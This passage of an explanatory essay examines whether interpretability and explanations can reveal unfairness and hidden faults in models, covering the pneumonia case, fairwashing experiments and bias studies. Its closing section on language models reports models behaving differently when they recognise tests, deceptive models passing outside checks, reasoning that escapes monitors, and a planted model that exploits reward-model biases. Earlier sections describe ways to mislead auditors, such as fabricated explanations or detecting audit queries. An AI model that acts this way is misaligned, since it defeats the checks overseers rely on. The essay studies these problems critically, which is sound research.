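They trace the need for explanations to *incompleteness*, a gap between what people want from a system and what they have written down as an objective or a test. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. A missile's position may be uncertain even after a system combines several sensor readings, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is. If the bank tests its model on 500 loans and the model gets 90% right, the bank can work out that the true accuracy is probably within three percentage points of that, and more loans would narrow the range. But if nobody has thought to check whether the model penalises career breaks, measuring its accuracy on more loans won't show whether it does.

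Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which a problem is incomplete:

- *Scientific understanding.* Researchers want knowledge, but they can't fully state what knowledge is, so they ask for explanations that they can turn into knowledge.
- *Safety.* Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail.
- *Ethics.* An idea of fairness may be too abstract to write into a program, or the bias may be one that nobody considered. Developers didn't set out to build gender bias into word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), but they found it there afterwards.
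- *Mismatched objectives.* A clinical system may aim for the best control of cholesterol and ignore whether patients will keep taking the drugs.
- *Trade-offs.* Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may compete in ways that people have to settle case by case.

The argument for using interpretability as a fallback works best for safety, ethics and mismatched objectives, where a fault may exist that nobody has described. It doesn't fit science, where the explanation is itself the goal and doesn't replace another criterion. It doesn't fit trade-offs either, because both goals may already have exact measures. People still have to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other, and reading the model's reasons won't settle that.

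Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept that many systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem and tested the system in practice so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include programs that choose advertisements, sort mail by postcode and prevent aircraft collisions.

Lipton similarly argues that someone who asks for an interpretation as well as a test score must care about something the score omits. Lipton concludes that the demand for interpretation arises where the formal objective differs from what matters when the model is used. For example, medical researchers may want to find causes of disease, as with smoking and cancer, but training only minimises error, which a model can do by using correlations.

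A mismatch shows that something is missing, but not that interpretability will provide it. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, complains that researchers offer interpretable models without asking what people want them for. Simple models share some of the faults that people blame on neural networks. A linear model can't distinguish an essential correlation from an accidental one either, and it captures human ideas of fairness no better than a neural network does. Explaining the calculations of lending software won't satisfy people who object that it doesn't know what a loan is.

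### The pneumonia model

The best argument for looking at a model's reasons comes from a case involving asthma and pneumonia, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

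The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, but using the rule to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. Nobody had written a test for this fault, and a model that followed the rule would have scored better on the usual accuracy test.

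The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. If hospitals also treated pregnant women more aggressively, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but changing a single weight would fix it.

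Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of model on records of 14,199 of the project's patients, with 46 features for each. It has the form

risk score = constant + Σ f<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>) + Σ f<sub>jk</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>, x<sub>k</sub>)

Each f<sub>j</sub> is a graph of how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. The second sum covers ten pairs of features, which a doctor can view as heat maps. The model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so in this case making the model readable didn't reduce its accuracy.

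The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. In the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that the old neural network had probably learned similar things about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed these patterns in the 1990s because the readable rules didn't include them.

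The researchers were right to fear that the network had other faults, but the readable model they relied on had revealed only one. They also needed medical knowledge from outside the data to see that the asthma rule was wrong. Inspection was most useful for finding out what to test, because once they had seen the problem, they could easily have written a test that changes "asthma" from no to yes in a patient's record and checks whether the predicted risk falls.

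### Where NIST draws the line

Standards bodies have also had to deal with criteria that resist measurement. NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a draft written while the agency was developing its AI framework, sorts them into three categories:

| Category | Criteria | How people assess them |
|---|---|---|
| Technical attributes | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, security and resilience | By a process that a computer could largely carry out |
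| Socio-technical attributes | Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety, absence of bias | By human judgement |
| Guiding principles | Fairness, accountability, transparency | With no consistent measure across domains, because they depend on context |

The categories are less firm than they appear in the table. The draft's overview groups transparency with human perception and privacy with the guiding principles, but the detailed lists swap the two.

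NIST describes the role of interpretability much as Doshi-Velez and Kim do. It calls interpretability "the glue that links transparency" to judgements about values such as privacy and safety. A decision-maker receives information about a system, makes sense of it, and decides whether the system is safe or has an unwanted bias. NIST warns that more information can make this harder by overloading the decision-maker.

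The draft also notes that people must choose the metrics and thresholds even for technical attributes. This suggests that most criteria involve both calculation and judgment. For example, a bank can prove that its training procedure satisfies differential privacy at ε = 2, but someone still has to decide whether that protects debt records well enough. Seeing why the model refused an applicant wouldn't help them decide that.

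### What has to be true for inspection to work

A reader can catch a fault by looking at a model's stated reasons only if those reasons match what the model does, the fault shows in them, and the reader recognises it. The asthma rule met all three conditions.

An interpretable model serves as its own explanation, but a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can misdescribe it. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophical paper on medical machine learning, describes tests of heat maps that are supposed to show which parts of an image a network used. Some methods produced similar maps for a properly trained network and for one trained on scrambled labels, which could not have learned what the labels meant. A company may also prefer a misleading explanation. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, accept that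 explanations can help uncover direct discrimination, but warn that they can also "fairwash" a model, making it look fairer than it is.

Recognising a fault depends on what the reader already knows. Any doctor knows that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. But Grote points out that medical knowledge has many gaps, so when a map highlights an unexpected region of a scan, a doctor may not be able to tell whether the model has made a mistake or found something new. How often people notice faults has to be tested in experiments.

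Some faults don't show in the reasons for a decision, even when the account is accurate and the reader is an expert. Suppose the bank uses its five-feature scorecard in two towns. In the first, half of each group scores six points or more. In the second, 60% of group A does but only 35% of group B, because fewer people in group B have had their accounts for more than five years. Only the second town has a gap in approval rates, but the scorecard is the same in both, so nobody could discover the gap by reading it. Each refusal in the second town would also come with a plausible reason, such as a new account. However, a reader would notice a line that took three points off everyone in group B, and the scorecard can help to explain a gap once the bank has measured it.

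**Memorised data** can be just as hard to see. In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc uses Anscombe's quartet to show how little people can learn about the data from a finished model. The quartet is four small datasets that look completely different on a graph but produce almost exactly the same fitted line. In one of them, ten of the 11 points have the same horizontal position, so the remaining point alone determines the slope. If each point were a customer, that line would depend heavily on one person's record, while a nearly identical line from another dataset would not. A reader could understand the line perfectly and still not know whether it depended on one person's record.

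An explanation of a decision on a submitted application doesn't cover the **worst-case inputs** that an attacker might find and submit later. With the bank's linear model, an officer could calculate from the weights that moving every input by slightly more than 0.2 would reverse a particular approval. This is a measurement, and it doesn't require judging whether the reasons for the approval were good.

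Cruder failures of robustness are easier to see. Grote cites a study of models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Many of them relied on text printed on the image or on the position of the patient's shoulders, which would probably mislead them at another hospital. A doctor who learned that a diagnosis rested on the printed text would know that something was wrong. Inspection works well for faults like this one and the asthma rule, where the model relies on a bad reason, but much less well for faults that appear only across many decisions or only when someone compares training runs.

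### Clarity, guarantees and track records

Leblanc objects that interpretability can't ensure the goals people want it for, because "it yields clarity, not a guarantee". Even in a readable model, harmless-looking inputs can stand in for a protected attribute, so people mostly establish fairness with statistics. Inputs can also stand in for personal information, which raises the same problem for privacy. Understanding a model may give someone an argument for or against trusting it and some insight into its weaknesses, but that doesn't mean the model is reliable or robust.

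Doshi-Velez and Kim could accept nearly all of this. They say only that interpretability can help people check other criteria "qualitatively", and that explanations are one of several ways to make gaps visible. The objection applies to anyone who treats a readable model as proof of fairness. Leblanc's remedy is to use explanation methods on interpretable models, partly because these methods can compute fairness metrics, but the bank could compute the group metrics without explaining the model.

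A more radical response is that good results are enough. Grote calls this view *reliabilism* and discusses two versions of it. The philosopher Alex London compares machine learning with medicine, where doctors prescribe drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Doctors can justify prescribing a drug with evidence, preferably from a randomised trial, that patients do better on it. London thinks medical models should meet the same standard. Durán and Jongsma base their version on work about computer simulations. They would trust a model because of validation, robustness checks, its record in earlier use and expert knowledge.

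Grote replies that the results of drug trials carry over to new settings better than those of model trials. A model's performance can change even between two hospitals in the same city. One model for detecting eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many images because of poor lighting. Grote also worries that doctors would defer to a validated model. He finds Durán and Jongsma's conditions too vague, because a model slightly better than a very bad predecessor might count as reliable.

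The Thai example supports interpretability less than it may seem to. People discovered the lighting problem by using the model in the hospital, and reading explanations of the model's outputs beforehand probably would not have revealed it. The case mainly shows that a model needs testing where people will use it, which a reliabilist can accept.

The pneumonia case is harder for reliabilists. Suppose a trial uses the model to decide where to treat 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have asthma. Compared with ordinary practice, the model lowers the death rate among the other 9,500 from 11% to 10%, which saves 95 lives. But it also sends asthma patients home, which raises their death rate from 5% to 15% and causes 50 more deaths. Overall, 45 fewer people die, so the trial looks like a success. Researchers would find the harm only if they thought to analyse the asthma patients separately, and by then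 those deaths would already have happened. The rule-based model revealed the danger before any trial began.

Datta and colleagues argue that fairness metrics and differential privacy, like explanations, are proxies for human values, and that using them can give the false impression that a system respects those values. They cite research in which people who understood demographic parity better tended to like it less. People also care about who gets their data, which differential privacy doesn't address. In a survey that Datta and colleagues cite, 64% of American adults were uncomfortable with outside research groups receiving their personal data, even to help improve society.

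A bank that reports equal true positive rates has not shown that its lending is fair in every sense that matters, so there is no simple contrast between solid metrics and vague explanations. But Datta and colleagues don't conclude that explanations should replace metrics, and they describe post-hoc explanations as unreliable indicators of fairness. Critics can at least see from a metric's formula what it leaves out, whereas it is much less clear which faults a loan officer has ruled out after looking at an explanation and finding nothing wrong.

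### Alignment as the missing test

For large language models, the main criterion without a complete test is now *alignment*, which means roughly that a model acts as its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody has tried. Developers have partial tests. *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, a German magazine article, reports that an automated system at the AI company Anthropic improved scores on ten benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour, but points out that these benchmarks don't measure alignment as a whole.

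Alignment is also harder to test than fairness, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses this problem in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in tests it could recognise as tests. A perfect score on such tests is weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that people can't rule out harmful behaviour in models whose workings they don't understand. Testing from outside is especially weak against deceit, since a deceptive model would try to pass. Amodei compares such testing to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. His long-term hope is for something like a brain scan, with a good chance of revealing a tendency to lie or seek power, along with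 many other faults. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

This is the fallback argument again, but its conditions are harder to meet. The bank's officers can read the whole scorecard, but Anthropic's researchers had identified only about 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that seem to correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. One exercise gave some evidence that the approach could work. A team deliberately gave a model a fault, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

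By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to concentrate on a long-term plan to understand models' mechanisms fully, had come to favour work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that a common check is becoming less dependable. Developers monitor many models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is also harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey therefore wants better ways to monitor models' internal activity directly. The team also investigates the causes of misbehaviour after it happens, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers.

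Other researchers had already given up on complete understanding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving particular safety problems and measuring its progress. Nanda, a member of the team, notes that a simple method of adjusting Claude Sonnet's internal activity did more to counter its awareness of being tested than complex methods did. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* is similarly sceptical of the maps of features. It reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different results, that a feature that seemed to mean "God" also responded to unrelated text, and that the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

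Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since estimated from early checks of one language model that roughly 90% of the units examined have one main function each. If that holds up, researchers may find it much easier to describe accurately what a model is doing. But Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the result and the excitement about it in *I Can See Everything*, doesn't think it means that interpretability will soon be solved, let alone alignment. Researchers could know what each unit represents without knowing which combinations would lead to harm.

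Nanda wants researchers to judge interpretability methods by their results on measurable tasks that stand in for real safety goals. This is sensible, but the goals themselves are still hard to measure, which is why people turned to interpretability. A method that finds a fault colleagues planted in a model can probably find other faults of that kind, but it may miss faults that arise in ordinary training and that nobody has thought to plant.

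## Do explanations reveal unfairness and hidden faults?

Researchers can plant a fault in a model, show people explanations of its predictions, and see whether those people find the fault. The incompleteness argument depends on people often finding faults, as they did with the asthma rule in the pneumonia project. Most experiments since then have been less encouraging.

### A hospital tag, stripes and a blur

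In one well-known early success for post-hoc explanations, a method showed that an image model recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But the people who set up such demonstrations usually already suspect a particular fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would help an engineer who has no idea what is wrong.

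Researchers trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added an irrelevant signal to the images of one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. For example, they pasted a tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that the model could learn to look for the tag instead of the bones.

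To check that a model relied on the tag, the researchers added it to images that the model had put in other classes. If more than 85% of these images moved to the pre-puberty class, they counted the model as reliant. They called a model normal if no signal moved 10% or more of the images to any class. This check measures reliance directly, without any explanation, but only someone who already suspects the tag can use it.

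They tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attributions mark the pixels that most influenced a prediction. Concept activation measures how sensitive the prediction of a class is to a user-chosen concept, such as the wrist bones or the tag. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

For feature attributions, they compared pairs of maps with a score for visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range over four attribution methods for the hand X-rays:

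| Measure | Maps compared | What a high score means | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The reliant model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | The method finds the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Unknown signal | The reliant and normal models' maps of images without the signal | The reliant model looks normal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
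| False alarm | The reliant and normal models' maps of images with the signal | The normal model looks reliant | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well but barely showed the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model wasn't using it, so an engineer who suspected the tag might wrongly conclude that a normal model relied on it. The method that was best at finding the tag also gave the most false alarms.

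The results for unknown signals are less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. In the hand X-ray experiment with the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is only weak similarity, so the reliant model's maps differed from the normal model's. But an engineer with only one model has no normal version to compare it with, and an unusual map of a hand wouldn't give her reason to worry about a tag that isn't in the picture.

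The other kinds of explanation had the same limitation. Concept activation revealed the tag if someone tested for it, but when the concepts were only parts of the hand, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model that relied on the tag from the normal one. Training-point ranking could reveal the tag if someone chose a tagged image to explain. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that extracts concepts automatically by cutting images into pieces, but it separated out the tag in only 25% of the images tested.

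They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to assess models that recognise dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible irrelevant signals. These are the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, with warning |
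|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attributions | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the reliant model. Explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, and people who saw feature attributions or concept scores rated it below the normal model. They may have sensed that something was wrong, but a hospital might well use an X-ray model that got a 3. Even with a warning, only the people who saw concept scores rejected the model.

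These experiments covered only images. Adebayo and colleagues cite related work on text, in which the success of attribution methods depended on the task and the kind of signal.

### Noticing a simple model's mistakes

Rudin's alternative is to use a model that people can read directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this helps people notice errors. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions.

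People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who saw the weights were also worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. Adebayo and colleagues summarise the study as finding that users struggled to debug linear models from their coefficients.

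In the experiments, participants could simulate the small model, so it was simulatable in Lipton's terms, but contrary to a common expectation, this didn't help them see when it was wrong. However, the mistakes were bad predictions for particular apartments, not a bad rule in the model. An expert with time to study a rule such as the one about asthma might do better.

### The same explanation, judged differently

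Unfairness is harder to plant than a hospital tag, because people disagree about what counts as unfair. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) studied how 160 online workers judged a model that predicts reoffending. The researchers trained one version on the COMPAS data, with race as an input, and another on data processed to reduce racial bias. The processing changed the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036 and left accuracy at about 67%.

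Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation:

- *Influence:* how strongly each feature counts for or against the person.
- *Demographic:* what share of people in each category, such as each age group, had the outcome that the model predicted.
- *Sensitivity:* which changes to this person's record would reverse the prediction.
- *Case-based:* how often people with the same record had the predicted outcome.

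Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how fairly the software had made each of six predictions. For two of the six, changing only the person's race would have reversed the original model's prediction.

On average, people rated the original model less fair than the processed one, and they rated the cases that depended on race lower. Explanations about the individual case, especially sensitivity explanations, made the difference between cases clearest. So explanations can help people notice unfairness, at least when they state plainly that the prediction depends on race.

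But the effect depended on what participants already believed. The third or so who thought that using race to predict crime was fair, or who had no strong view, didn't rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. Among people who objected to using race, the sensitivity explanation lowered ratings considerably. People who trusted machine learning in general also gave higher ratings, particularly when the explanation described the whole model. The finding about sensitivity explanations is somewhat tentative, because it became statistically significant only after Dodge and colleagues added participants' prior views to the analysis.

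A sensitivity explanation reports whether the prediction changes when a program changes one fact at a time and runs the model again. Dodge and colleagues had already run this test to find the 23 cases in which the prediction depended on race. A bank could do the same for every applicant without showing anyone an explanation, though the test would still miss discrimination through proxies such as postcode.

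### A fair-looking account of an unfair model

Participants in these studies received honest explanations, but a company worried about an audit could choose an explanation that makes its model look good. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) formally defined the problem of finding such an explanation and built a program that solves it.

Let b be the company's real model, which nobody outside can inspect, and let X be a group of people who have complained about it. The company looks for a readable model c that agrees with b on most of X but treats the protected groups more equally. It then presents c as the explanation of b. Two numbers measure how well this works:

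fidelity = share of people in X for whom c(x) = b(x)

unfairness = |P(c(x) = 1 | s = 1) − P(c(x) = 1 | s = 0)|

Here s is the protected attribute, so unfairness is the gap in demographic parity. The program, LaundryML, searches for lists of rules that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement with b + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

A larger β gives more weight to looking fair, and a larger λ gives shorter lists. The program produces 50 lists for each setting, and the company can pick the one that suits it best.

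An explanation can conceal a model's unfairness even if it disagrees with the model on few decisions. In the earlier example, the bank's model approved 560 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 380 of 1,000 in group B, a gap of 18 percentage points. Suppose a rule list makes the same decisions, except that it refuses 90 of the applicants the model approved in group A and approves 90 of those the model refused in group B. It then approves 470 in each group, so its unfairness is zero. It disagrees with the model on only 180 of 2,000 applicants, which makes its fidelity 91%.

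Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two real datasets. They kept the rule lists that were at most half as unfair as the real model, and selected the one with the highest fidelity:

| | Predicting income (protected attribute: sex) | Predicting reoffending (protected attribute: race) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness of the real model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity | 90.8% | 74.8% |

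A separate auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important input to the real income model but the least important input to the rule list.

The income result is more worrying, because one person is much less able to detect the deception than a group. People who compared their decisions and explanations might notice that a rule list contradicted a quarter of the real decisions about reoffending. For each of 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected, the program found a separate rule list that also rejected her but treated men and women with similar records exactly equally. A woman who sees only her own decision and explanation cannot tell that something is wrong.

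The deception works only on people who rely on the explanation. LaundryML leaves the real decisions unchanged, so an auditor who obtains them and each applicant's group can calculate the approval rates of 56% and 38% directly. The risk isn't limited to rule lists. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) cites several demonstrations that developers can make an unfair model's feature attributions look innocent.

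### Can an explanation certify fair reasoning?

Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc methods could never certify that a model reasons fairly, however much researchers improve them. They are concerned with unfairness that approval rates may not show. For example, a bank's model might approve two similar applicants from different groups but count debt more heavily against one and give the other more credit for income. By their definition, explanations are fair if they have the same distribution in each group among people who are alike in every way relevant to the task.

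Their proposition covers any post-hoc method that can only submit inputs to a model and observe its outputs. For every such method, they claim, there is a fair model and an unfair one that receive identical explanations. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Take an unfair model and a fair one.
2. Build a third model that acts like the unfair model on real applicants and like the fair model on whatever the auditor submits.
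3. The explanation method sees only the answers to the auditor's queries, so it gives the third model the same explanations as the fair one.
4. The bank uses the third model, and real applicants get the unfair treatment.

They conclude that post-hoc explanation methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness".

The second step assumes that the model can detect an auditor's queries. This is plausible for methods like LIME, because some of the altered applications they submit will be absurd, such as one from a 19-year-old with a 30-year-old account. The bank could write a routine that treats absurd applications fairly. If the auditor submits only real applications, mixed in with the bank's ordinary business, the routine can't detect them. They still wouldn't cover every possible applicant, but the bank would have much less room to cheat.

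The proof also assumes that the auditor can't look inside the model. Gradient maps and concept activation use a model's internals, so the proof doesn't apply to them, even though people usually class them as post-hoc methods. Their results in the hospital-tag experiments suggest that access to the internals is not enough by itself. But an auditor who could read the bank's code might find the routine.

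A model that detects test cases could distort a fairness metric as well as an explanation, if the auditor calculated the metric from test cases. The metric has an advantage only when the auditor can calculate it from the bank's actual decisions.

Popoola and Sheppard add that an auditor who relies on post-hoc inspection gets "a lower bound on procedural fairness". This seems to be a mistake, because a lower bound would guarantee at least some fairness, and they also say that a model can pass every such audit and be profoundly unfair. If changing an applicant's group reverses a decision, the auditor has evidence of a fault, but finding no such case proves little, much as a failed attack on a model doesn't establish that its training was private.

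### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 scientific articles to find out what researchers expect explanations to do for fairness. They grouped the claims into seven types and collected objections to each:

| Claim: explanations… | Main objection |
|---|---|
| help to achieve fairness, in some unspecified sense | Fairness has several conflicting meanings, and people may fully understand a model and still find it unfair |
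| let people report whether a model meets a formal definition | A low importance score for a protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for parity between groups |
| help people find the sources of unfairness | The analysis depends on a definition of fairness, and often on causal assumptions that may be false |
| help people reduce unfairness | Removing the influence of a protected attribute can make things worse if the same facts predict differently in each group |
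| inform people's judgements of fairness | Explanations can mislead people, by accident or on purpose |
| make people see a system as fairer | People may come to see an unfair system as fair |
| let people put their own ideas of fairness into practice | Common methods don't give people the cues they need to correct unfair decisions |

The second objection is the most damaging in practice, because many auditors use feature attributions to check whether a model gives much weight to sex or race, and conclude that it is fair if it doesn't. But other features can act as proxies that carry the same information. Base rates also matter, since a model may need to take group membership into account to approve equal shares of two groups whose records differ.

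The fourth objection raises the same problem as the car insurer example. In one of the survey's examples, richer students can afford to take a university entrance test several times, so the same score may mean different things for different groups. A model can adjust for this only if its inputs include the student's group.

The sixth claim is about perceived fairness. Deck and colleagues cite one study in which how fair people found a decision depended mainly on whether it favoured them, and another in which explanations raised trust even though the researchers had presented the model as unfair. Deck and colleagues suggest aiming for accurate perceptions, so that people regard a system as fair only when it is.

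The survey analyses what authors claim and does not pool estimates of how well explanations work. Its main search ended in September 2022, so it includes little on large language models. Its advice is still useful: anyone who makes a claim about explanations and fairness should state which explanation method they mean, which kind of fairness, how the method leads to that fairness, and who benefits.

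### Showing people how biased the advice is

An explanation can also describe unfairness directly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) gave people a chart showing the overall size and direction of an AI adviser's ethnic bias, and how much each input, such as the number of previous crimes, contributed to it.

Forty-eight Americans, with equal numbers of Black and white participants and of men and women, decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles were based on the COMPAS data. Daish and colleagues copied each criminal history across both races and sexes, so that the groups had the same records and the same rate of reoffending. Each participant made decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus the chart, in an order that varied between participants.

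For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute gap between the two racial groups on several measures. These are the averages in percentage points:

| Gap between racial groups | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of decisions | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Share denied parole | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Share of non-reoffenders denied parole | 39.6 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
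| Share of reoffenders granted parole | 34.4 | 26.0 | 19.8 |

The gaps between men and women shrank similarly, with the accuracy gap falling from 24.5 to 17.2 to 11.0 points. After correction for the number of tests, the differences across the three conditions were statistically significant for the first three rows of the table but not the last. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

Advice without the chart produced about two thirds of the total fall in the accuracy gap between races, and nearly 90% of the fall in the gap for non-reoffenders. Yet the advice contained no information about who would reoffend, because the researchers had arranged for it to recommend granting and denying parole equally often, whatever the candidate's race, sex or later conduct.

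Chance is a simpler explanation for the pattern. Participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with advice and the chart, and gaps due to chance are larger in smaller samples. Suppose a participant has no bias and a 60% probability of being right about each candidate. With four candidates from each group, she could easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. On average, chance alone would produce a gap of about 27 points with eight decisions, 19 with 16 and 14 with 32. The reported gaps in accuracy are close to these figures or below them.

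Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study showed no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. They chose absolute gaps so that one participant's bias against Black candidates wouldn't cancel out another's bias against white candidates, but this also stops chance differences from cancelling out. Repeating the study with equal numbers of decisions in each condition would settle the matter. Until then, the study provides little evidence that the chart made anyone fairer.

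The study also found that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% to 63%. This rise may also be an artefact. Half of the candidates reoffended, so if participants were right 60% of the time overall, more than 55% of their denials taken together must have been correct. The 45% figure probably comes from averaging each participant's share, including the shares of people who denied parole to very few candidates.

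If the effect is real, its cause is still unclear. The charts showed randomly generated bias figures, so participants couldn't have used them to correct real errors in the advice. The charts may simply have reminded people to think about bias. Daish and colleagues believe that varying the order of the conditions rules this out, but the reminder appeared in only one condition. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias from the charts 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, although they found this version of the system the hardest to use.

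The chart expressed bias as a difference in positive predictive value, the measure behind predictive parity. To make a real chart, someone would have to choose that metric, collect the outcomes for both groups and calculate the difference. A fairness explanation of this kind therefore presents a measurement to the person making the decision, and a bank can't provide one until it has measured the bias.

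### Language models

A large language model can give reasons for its decisions, but those reasons are also output from the model. Popoola and Sheppard list three open problems with them. The reasons may be unrelated to the computation that produced the decision, they may differ between groups even when the decisions do not, and safety training may lead a model to omit reasons that are accurate but sensitive.

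In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found bias in language models' hiring decisions that the models' written reasoning did not reveal. They asked the models whether to interview job applicants, and varied the signs of each applicant's race and sex. In simple tests, telling a model not to discriminate removed the bias. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

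The remedy used the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Karvonen and Marks compared the activations for different groups to find one direction that corresponded to race and another to sex. While a model was assessing an applicant, they shifted its activations along each direction to a neutral value. The gaps in interview rates then fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below one point, with little loss in the models' general performance.

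This is a success for interpretability research, but nobody had to read an explanation and decide whether the reasons were good. The researchers found the bias by counting interviews, and confirmed in the same way that they had reduced it. Reading the models' stated reasons had failed to reveal the bias.

In the exercise that Amodei cites, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), people did have to interpret what they found. The researchers trained a model to give whatever answers it expected *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, to score highly. The model learned from invented documents that reward models have certain odd biases, and further training rewarded it for exploiting some of them. It also exploited others that the training had never rewarded, which confirmed that it had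 picked up the general objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data discovered the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The successful teams combined maps of the model's features with searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, so the exercise doesn't show how much the maps contributed. The researchers could score each team's answer because they had planted the objective.

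More elaborate tools have done poorly in comparisons with simpler methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored methods on whether they could detect known concepts inside two of Google's Gemma models and steer the models towards those concepts. Ordinary written instructions steered the models better than any tested method of editing their activations. For detection, taking the difference between two average activations, much as Karvonen and Marks did, worked better than maps of features.

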